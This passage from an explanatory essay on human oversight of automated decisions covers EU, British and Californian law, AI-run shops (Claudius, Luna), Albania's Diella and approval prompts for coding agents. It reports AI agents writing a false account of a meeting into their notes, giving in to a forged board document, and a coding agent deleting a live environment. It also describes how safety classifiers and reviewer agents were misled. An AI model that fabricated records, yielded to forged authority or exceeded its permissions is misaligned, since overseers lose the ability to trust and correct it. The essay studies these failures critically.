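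Other provisions make a token decision harder to defend. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have competence, training and the authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This protection would have helped the staff of the Polish job centres. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how their automated systems' decisions affect workers. A test with planted errors would suit this evaluation, though the directive does not require one.

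The platform must give a suspended driver written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and a contact person who can discuss them. If the driver asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks with a precise and substantiated answer. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. In a country that missed the deadline, a suspended driver would still have to rely mainly on Article 22, despite its exceptions and the disputes over what "solely" means, or sue the state for failing to pass the law.

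### California defines human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency finished its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

Unlike the British Act, the rules define human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements cover the conditions of competence, information and authority, but again omit time. Even so, nobody can analyse a loan application in twelve seconds, so the clerk with the list would not count as involved.

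An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The agency removed this after businesses objected, much as EU negotiators had dropped "predominantly" from the GDPR. If a reviewer meets the definition, the rules on automated decisions do not apply, however strongly the score influenced the result. If a careful loan officer nearly always followed a SCHUFA score, the score might count as an automated decision in Europe, but California's rules would not cover the bank's use of it.

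Where the rules apply, a business may let software make the decision, but it must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the system reached its result, and let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It can also refuse for some uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work, if the system works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Californians can therefore sometimes refuse an automated decision in advance, a right British law does not guarantee.

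In 2025 California's legislature sought more protection for workers by passing SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. The bill would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to deactivate a contractor's account. If an employer relied *primarily* on the system, a person would have had to examine its output and gather other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. The bill used the idea of regulating primary reliance, which the privacy agency and the EU had both abandoned, but added a requirement that a court could check by finding out whether the reviewer had gathered other evidence.

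Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. He shared some of the concern about harm to workers but thought the bill too broad, because it required notices from businesses that used even innocuous tools. He also cited the new privacy rules as a reason to wait. His objection to the notices is fair, since an employer can hardly give staff useful warnings about every spreadsheet, but it doesn't apply to the bill's provisions on dismissal. The privacy rules do cover dismissal, but they let an employer use software to dismiss someone as long as a person hears the appeal, while SB 7 would have required a person to be involved before the worker lost the job.

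### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

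Ten months earlier, Britain had stopped requiring organisations to justify leaving most decisions about people to software. The two policies are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. Burnham was talking about whether people can still direct and stop the most capable systems. A country could guarantee that and also let banks refuse loans by computer, since a bank can switch off its scoring system whenever it likes. In Bovens's terms this is control without accountability, and the bank's ability to switch the system off doesn't help the student it turned down.

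It is also easy to promise that humans will "always" keep control when nobody has defined control. British law now contains two definitions, one that requires meaningful human involvement and one, for the intelligence services, that requires only an opportunity to get involved. If the compact adopted the second, governments could keep the promise even if their overseers never intervened. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so for now people in Britain who want to challenge a machine's refusal must rely on the 2025 Act.

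### The rules side by side

| Law | Who must decide | What a review must include | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Articles 22A–22D | Software may decide alone, with limits for sensitive data | "Meaningful" involvement, judged partly by the extent of profiling | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
| EU, Article 22 | A person, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows automation | Under the 2018 guidelines, authority, competence and all relevant data | Human intervention, a chance to respond, and a way to contest the decision; if a law allows automation, that law sets the safeguards |
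| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (overseer rules from December 2027 at the earliest) | The Act does not reserve the decision for a person | Competent, trained overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | In many cases, an explanation of the system's part in the decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive (through national law) | A person, for suspensions, dismissals and similar harm | Competent, trained staff who can override the system without being punished for it | Written reasons, a review answered within two weeks, and correction or compensation |
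| California's privacy rules (from January 2027 for existing systems) | Software may decide alone | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | Notice, an explanation, and usually an opt-out or an appeal to a person |

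## AI agents as managers: Anthropic's shop and Albania's virtual minister

The laws in the table mostly deal with one decision about one person, such as whether to grant a loan. An AI agent that runs a business makes hundreds of varied decisions. Most of them, such as how to price a can of cola, don't affect anyone enough to trigger Article 22. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, began testing an agent in this role in 2025. By August 2026, an agent in a later experiment had recommended dismissing a shop worker, who then lost the job.

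### A shop in the lunchroom

For about a month in 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. According to the instructions quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent owned the business, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The staff nicknamed the agent Claudius.

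Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, though the set-up did not reveal this to Claudius. Its email tool could not send real emails, so it could deal with outside suppliers only through people.

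The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. One employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end the codes, but was offering them again within days.

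That exchange looks like the first half of accountability in Bovens's sense, because somebody asked for a justification and Claudius answered, even accepting the criticism. But Claudius had no money of its own to lose, whereas a human shopkeeper who kept breaking such promises would eventually lose money or the job.

A stranger episode showed that an agent's account of itself may be unreliable. On 31 March Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the staff this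 explanation and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and Claudius's own explanation was fluent but false. An investigator who relied on Claudius's notes would have found the same invented meeting in them. To hold anyone to account for what an agent did, a forum needs records that the agent does not write.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports much better results from a second phase. Claudius now ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and also had machines in New York and London. Weeks in which it lost money largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a person before it bought anything.

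Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Seymour Cash rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It therefore overrode Claudius on roughly 11% of these requests, at least twice the estimated rate for the staff who check RisCanvi's scores in Catalonia. Yet Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash's management.

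One reason is that both agents used the same underlying model and shared its blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed now, Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A reviewer who knows only what the first decision-maker knows will seldom catch this kind of mistake.

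It was also easy to mislead the agents about who was in charge. Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system next, somebody produced a fake document in which the company's board suspended Seymour Cash's approval powers. The two agents discussed it, Seymour Cash gave in, and everything became free.

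Procedure did help. Anthropic made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which led to higher prices, longer waits and fewer promises it could not keep.

### Whose job it is in a team of agents

Claudius offered a job as a security officer to an employee who had reported thefts. The pay was $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When another employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it deflected blame, as people in organisations often do, by replying that the chief executive would have had to approve the job anyway.

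A team of agents might also check its work less carefully than a single agent would, if each one leaves the checking to another. This could have contributed to the onion contract, which both agents were ready to go ahead with, though a simpler explanation is that neither considered the law. A possible remedy is to appoint one agent as safety lead to check what the others do.

A human safety officer who neglects the job can be disgraced or sacked, which is presumably part of why the post works. An agent has nothing comparable at stake, but the title could still help by settling whose job it is to check, so that no agent can assume it is another's. The lunchroom shop offers a little evidence for this. A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was a more successful addition than Seymour Cash, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate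 from Claudius's.

In Hart's terms, a safety lead would have role responsibility but no liability. The role would still be useful because, if a team of agents produced faulty software, the company would know which agent should have caught the fault and could rewrite its instructions or replace the model. Bovens would call this control. A customer harmed by the fault needs a person to question, and the obvious candidate is whoever assembled the team and decided how it would check its work. A company that named the safety lead instead would be doing much what Claudius did with its chief executive.

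Not every appointment would help. Seymour Cash had a title and clear powers, but it shared Claudius's eagerness to please, and its targets were about sales. This is only one case, but it suggests that giving an agent a high rank achieves little unless the role also defines what the agent must check.

### Luna hires staff and recommends a dismissal

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from office fridges to businesses with human workers. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, called it Andon Market, and gave an agent named Luna a company credit card, internet access and $100,000. Luna also runs on Claude, though reports differ on which version. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes how Luna designed the shop, hired the staff, and decides what to sell and at what price. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026)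 adds that Luna bought 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. By August the shop had not made a profit.

Claudius had needed a person's permission for each purchase, but Luna apparently does not. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists tinned seafood, greeting cards and changes to employees' schedules among the things Luna had approved that week without asking anyone first. The post also claims that Luna owns the outcomes: "If this store fails, it's my failure". This statement commits Luna to nothing, and it is hard to find a sense in which it is true. Andon Labs signed the lease and put up the money, and it would owe the landlord and the staff if the shop closed.

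Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. It promises that "for now" nobody's livelihood "depends on an AI’s judgment alone" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

The promise had its first real test that summer, over a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under a handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook was no longer in the agent's memory. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training, but for months it took no action under the contract. In Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026), one of the staff called it the easiest job he had ever had and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity".

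According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissing the worker. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, since Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation. The company announced that, as far as it knew, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee.

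The word "fired" seems to give Luna too much credit. A human branch manager asked the same question by head office would have had a fair idea of the answer it wanted, and the people who asked Luna also reviewed its decision. Cigna and Uber had insisted that people made decisions which their critics attributed to software. Andon Labs did almost the reverse, crediting an agent with a decision that people had prompted, checked and carried out. But it was open about the reminder, and a company that wants to show what agents can do has less to gain than an insurer from hiding the machine's part.

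Andon Labs also reran the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same conclusion, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Nobody can rerun a human manager's decision, so no tribunal has had this kind of evidence about a dismissal before. The evidence would be more useful if the company also ran the test without the question about fit.

Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the company's managers intervene in Luna's decisions only if they are illegal or unethical. A dismissal that was merely harsh might therefore stand. But the worker at least knows who the employer is, and Andon Labs has the logs and can explain how the recommendation came about.

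The company also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The café has passed an inspection by the Swedish labour protection authorities, though this presumably concerned working conditions more than the agent's choice of staff. If the agent rejected applicants on its own, the company would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

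Andon Labs, which owns both businesses, exists to find out how agents fail, and an ordinary employer might supervise them much less closely. Andon Labs does not expect human supervision to last, either. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's entry on the start-up investor's website, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", yet at Andon Market it took a human to notice that the AI manager had lost its rules.

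### Albania's minister for tenders

Albania has given an AI system, Diella, a higher title than any company has, but apparently much less to decide. Diella began as a chatbot that the country's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. He said that it would gradually take over deciding who wins public tenders, and that this would rid them of corruption.

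The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Albania's constitution requires a minister to be eligible to stand for parliament, which means being an adult citizen. The president's decree partly avoided the problem by making Rama responsible for setting up and operating Diella. Under that reading, Rama is legally the minister and Diella is a tool he uses. This answers the constitutional objection fairly well, but it also makes Diella's title merely symbolic, because parliament's powers to question and remove a minister mean nothing when applied to a chatbot.

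The decree is close to the weaker form of the principle, in which a named person answers for what the machine decides, but so far it has had little to apply to. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's news service, the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported her announcement that its use would begin that autumn. If AI had not yet entered procurement by then, Diella is very unlikely to have chosen the winners of tenders over the previous year.

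Its visible work has been presentation. Around mid-November it introduced a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. Around then, Rama also announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

The agency that built Diella has come under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for the misuse of public money. These allegations concern people and are not evidence that Diella has rigged anything, but they expose the weak point in Rama's promise. Although a program cannot take a bribe, the person who writes its criteria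 for ranking bids can. The Tricot report warned in 1975 that power tends to pass from the responsible official to the people who build the model.

### Who could explain and who bore the loss

The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom could harm hardly anyone outside the experiment. The companies that set it up presumably absorbed its losses, and they could read the messages, change the instructions and take back control. Customers mostly benefited, and some bought a tungsten cube for less than the shop had paid for it.

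Andon Market's problems have begun to affect its customers. In June John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to accept any form of payment. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, some of which Luna did not answer, and the mugs arrived broken. The loss was small, but the only person the customers could talk to had no power to sell them a mug or explain the manager's emails.

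Job applicants had more to lose and less chance of finding out why they were rejected. Luna offered some of them work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and it did not always say it was an AI unless asked. Its stated reason for turning down computer science students was that they had no retail experience. That reason is intelligible and may well have been the real one. But Claudius's account of a meeting with security that never happened shows why somebody should check an agent's stated reasons against the logs. An applicant who thinks a person made the decision does not know to ask for that check.

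A company that lost a large contract because of Diella could be much worse off than any of them. Under the decree it could blame Rama, but a prime minister cannot know why one bid scored lower than another. The agency's engineers might know, but they would be explaining their own work while their employer was under investigation. Before Diella ranks any bids, the government could name an official for each tender who can reconstruct the ranking and has the power to change it before anyone signs the contract.

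## Approving what software agents do

Claudius needed a person's permission to buy anything. Coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer, have usually worked under a similar rule. At certain points, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex stops and shows the programmer an approval prompt, a request for permission to take its next action.

### What the prompt asks

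Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a shop's website. The agent reads the code without asking permission, then proposes a command that would delete some old files. The programmer can allow the command, refuse it, or allow it and tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind.

Developers require approval for different actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked before running commands or modifying files. OpenAI's Codex asks less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. OpenAI says that under one common setting, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project's folder but must ask before editing files elsewhere or using the network. It must also ask before using an outside tool labeled "destructive", but this protects the user only if the tool's maker applied the label.

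When a user tells an agent not to ask again, permission for one action can become permission for almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands. Some allowed every command, and far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off altogether.

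Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people who still saw the prompts approved 93% of them, and in August it reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that anybody was careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, which suggests that they paid more attention to a plan than to a single command.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

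The testers were not working on their own code, and a programmer who could lose a real database might look more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. Still, low stakes alone do not easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session.

### A second machine does the checking

The change was to let software answer most of the prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", unless the user has chosen otherwise. In late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic describes how it handles a proposed action:

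1. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading files and editing the project's own files, along with anything the user has allowed in a narrow standing rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program.
2. A classifier, itself a Claude model, gives a quick yes or no on everything else and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before it decides.
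4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. Seymour Cash lacked this protection when it discussed a forged board document with Claudius and gave up its powers.

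In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human check of that quality would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, and would have brought back every interruption that auto mode removes.

The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

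OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April 2026, but left it optional. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the change with 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 of them within its sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but a separate reviewer agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three.

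The reviewer agent thus approved 99% of requests, a higher rate than the human users of Claude Code. It also refused 90.3% of artificial test examples in which an agent overstepped its instructions, so the high approval rate does not by itself show that it was a rubber stamp. Trębacz and colleagues warn that attackers in their tests sometimes misled the reviewer into approving a command, and that it never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox.

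For routine work, the evidence favours having the second machine approve commands over having a tired person do it. The evidence is weaker when the alternative is a person who reads each command carefully. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such people, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode also changes what the programmer can explain afterwards. A programmer who approved a deletion was shown the command and can be asked why they allowed it. If auto mode was on, the programmer may never have seen the command and, like the bank director with the scoring system, can explain only why they trusted the classifier.

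### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in a service that customers use to track their spending. Two months later, the *Financial Times* linked the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, but Amazon disputed the link.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although AWS normally required it.

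Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

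These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can choose a destructive action and a badly configured role can let it through. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but that does not show that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment.

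"User error" also does not specify what the user did wrong. If Kiro displayed the deletion and the engineer approved it, the engineer made a decision and should have to explain it. If the engineer had given Kiro a standing permission, the mistake was trusting it with too much. If a colleague had set up the role, the engineer may not have known what Kiro could do. Neither account establishes which of these happened, or whether a prompt appeared.

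Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Only the company could have introduced that rule, which suggests that the fault was not only the engineer's. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have so much access without peer review, "AI or not". On that view, the people who designed AWS's permissions have at least as much to explain as the engineer.

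A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to Fortune (2026). An internal document prepared for a review meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a later Fortune article (2026). Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI and again attributed it to user error. The deletion may have corrected a mistake, but if it did not, the people at the meeting lost a fact they needed to question those responsible.

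### How approving wears people down

Peer review helps only if the second person checks carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that the design of current agents makes careful checking unlikely, and describes the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Approving an agent's actions is difficult partly because the programmer who wants it to finish the task is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assumed that code is correct if it passes automated tests.

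Distrust of the machine does not seem to ensure that people check its work. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, a company that sells code-checking software. Of those who replied, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely. This could happen without anybody intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk but does not measure it in a deployed agent.

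The evidence for fatigue within a session is fairly good, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it. The evidence that people lose their skills over months of using agents is weaker. It includes developers' own reports and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a result only distantly related to failing to spot a dangerous command. One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is still under way. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

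Researchers have tried some of the proposed remedies on other systems, such as asking reviewers to record their own view first and planting known errors in the work they review. An employer could also give reviewers who miss planted errors a break or more training, move people between tasks, and drop targets that reward fast approval. The person who approves an action should not benefit from it. That would rule out the usual arrangement, in which the programmer waiting for the result also answers the prompts. The paper warns that measuring reviewers closely is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge reviewers' performance.

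Most of these remedies take too long to apply to hundreds of prompts a day. When an agent works through a long chain of actions, approving each one soon becomes impossible. The alternative is to require approval only for some actions, depending on how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. An agent could then read a file without approval but would need it to delete a database.

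Kiro's own developers work in roughly this way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes an agent had diagnosed the fault and recommended a response. The engineer on call read the agent's brief and made the decision. Nearly 97% of the agent's actions only read information, so a person can approve the rest without constant interruptions. But the engineer depended on the agent's account of which explanations it had ruled out, and had to judge that account in the middle of the night.

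Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose a stricter rule that an organisation should widen an agent's powers only where it has evidence that it can detect failures and recover from them safely. They add that having a button to take over from the agent does not prove that anyone has effective control. By this standard, AWS widened Kiro's powers too early, since it added the second check only after the outage.

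### Clearing a backlog of refunds

Suppose an online shop has 2,000 unanswered refund requests and tells an agent to clear the backlog. The agent could pay everyone or refuse everyone, but the shop wants neither. A supervisor has to answer to the customers and the shop's owner for the result.

She could approve each action, but at 30 seconds a request this would take her almost 17 hours. She can see from a prompt exactly what will happen, such as a payment of €42 for a particular order, but not whether the customer is owed the money. If she opens the order and reads the complaint, she can fairly answer for the decision, but she has done much of the work herself. If she only clicks, it would be fair to blame her for not saying that the task was impossible, but hardly for each wrong refund. She may also miss a pattern, such as 40 refunds going to the same address, because she sees them one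 at a time.

She could approve a plan instead. The agent might propose to refund goods returned within 30 days, refuse claims without a receipt, and refer any claim above €200 to her. She can see within a minute that the receipt rule is unfair to people who received the goods as gifts. She can therefore answer for the rules and explain them to a customer who objects, but she cannot know whether the agent will read every receipt correctly or keep to the plan.

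Having her sign the plan electronically would not close this gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a digital signature can prove that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that this person understood and intended a particular action the agent took later. If the agent pays a fraudster, the signature shows only that the supervisor let it make payments.

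She could instead set limits in advance, such as allowing refunds of up to €50 each and €5,000 a day in total, paid only to the card the customer used. She would not know which refunds the agent would make, but she would know the most it could pay out in a day. She can fairly answer for choosing those figures and for failing to foresee an obvious abuse, as the head of the research group answers for her agent's messages.

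The limits must be kept where the agent cannot change or forget them. Surapani and colleagues argue that an independent control should check every action as the agent attempts it, and that instructions to the model are not enough, as Luna's forgotten handbook showed. If the payment system itself rejects a refund of €51, the limit still applies even if the agent forgets it. The supervisor probably cannot test the control herself, so whoever built it should answer for whether it works.

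Limits on spending protect the shop better than its customers, because a wrongful refusal costs the shop nothing. A checkpoint based on reversibility can have the same bias. Refusals look safer to automate because the shop can reverse them at any time, whereas a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover. But the shop will normally reverse a refusal only if the customer complains, and many people won't bother over €42. The supervisor should therefore treat refusals as risky too.

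Finally, she could let the agent finish and audit its decisions afterwards. This is the only method that shows her what happened, provided she has good records. Surapani and colleagues would have the log include the original instruction, the authority behind each action, each tool's inputs and outputs, and whether a control allowed or blocked the action. The agent must not be able to alter the log, given what Claudius put in its notes.

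An audit is likely to find common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the agent decided 100 of the 2,000 requests wrongly, a random sample of 100 would contain about five of the errors, and almost certainly at least one. If it decided only ten wrongly, the same sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. After an audit she can fairly answer for whether she looked, what she found and how quickly she corrected the errors, but not for failing to stop them, because the agent had already made the payments and sent the refusals before she looked.

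A sensible supervisor would combine these methods. She could correct the plan, set the limits, and have the agent send her every proposed refusal and every claim above €50 before acting on it. If that left her with 200 cases, she could spend five minutes on each in the 17 hours it would have taken to click through all 2,000. She could then read each file and explain the decision to the customer. For the other 1,800, she could explain the rules and limits, and use the log to reconstruct any refund that a customer or the owner questioned. Auditing 100 of these at the same pace would take about eight more hours, which the shop would have to give her.

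## Making companies answer for what their machines decide

When a shop's software agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may not care whether the supervisor approved a plan or set a spending limit. If the shop won't pay, the customer can sue, and a court must decide whether the shop is liable for what its software did.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction within a week and emailed the airline for months. An employee eventually conceded that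 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of a website for which Air Canada was responsible.

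The famous phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's argument. The actual argument was broader in one way, because taken literally it would also have freed the airline from liability for what a human employee told a customer.

Rivers found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but it could not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

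Moffatt never learned why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers seems to have inferred the lack of care from the error itself and from the airline's failure to justify it. This was enough to settle a dispute over a fare, but it left open who, if anyone, had tested the chatbot.

### California bars the excuse

California has since abolished this kind of defence by statute. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the signing of the bill, AB 316, in October 2025. The bill added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which forbids defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence to argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm.

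AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts presents it as a corollary of the 1979 IBM line, because if a machine cannot be held accountable, accountability moves to the people and organisations behind it. The 1979 page used the same premise to bar computers from making decisions, whereas AB 316 allows them to decide but stops their owners from using that as an excuse.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee sets out the older rule in state law, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Someone who sues a company for negligence over its AI must still prove, roughly, that:

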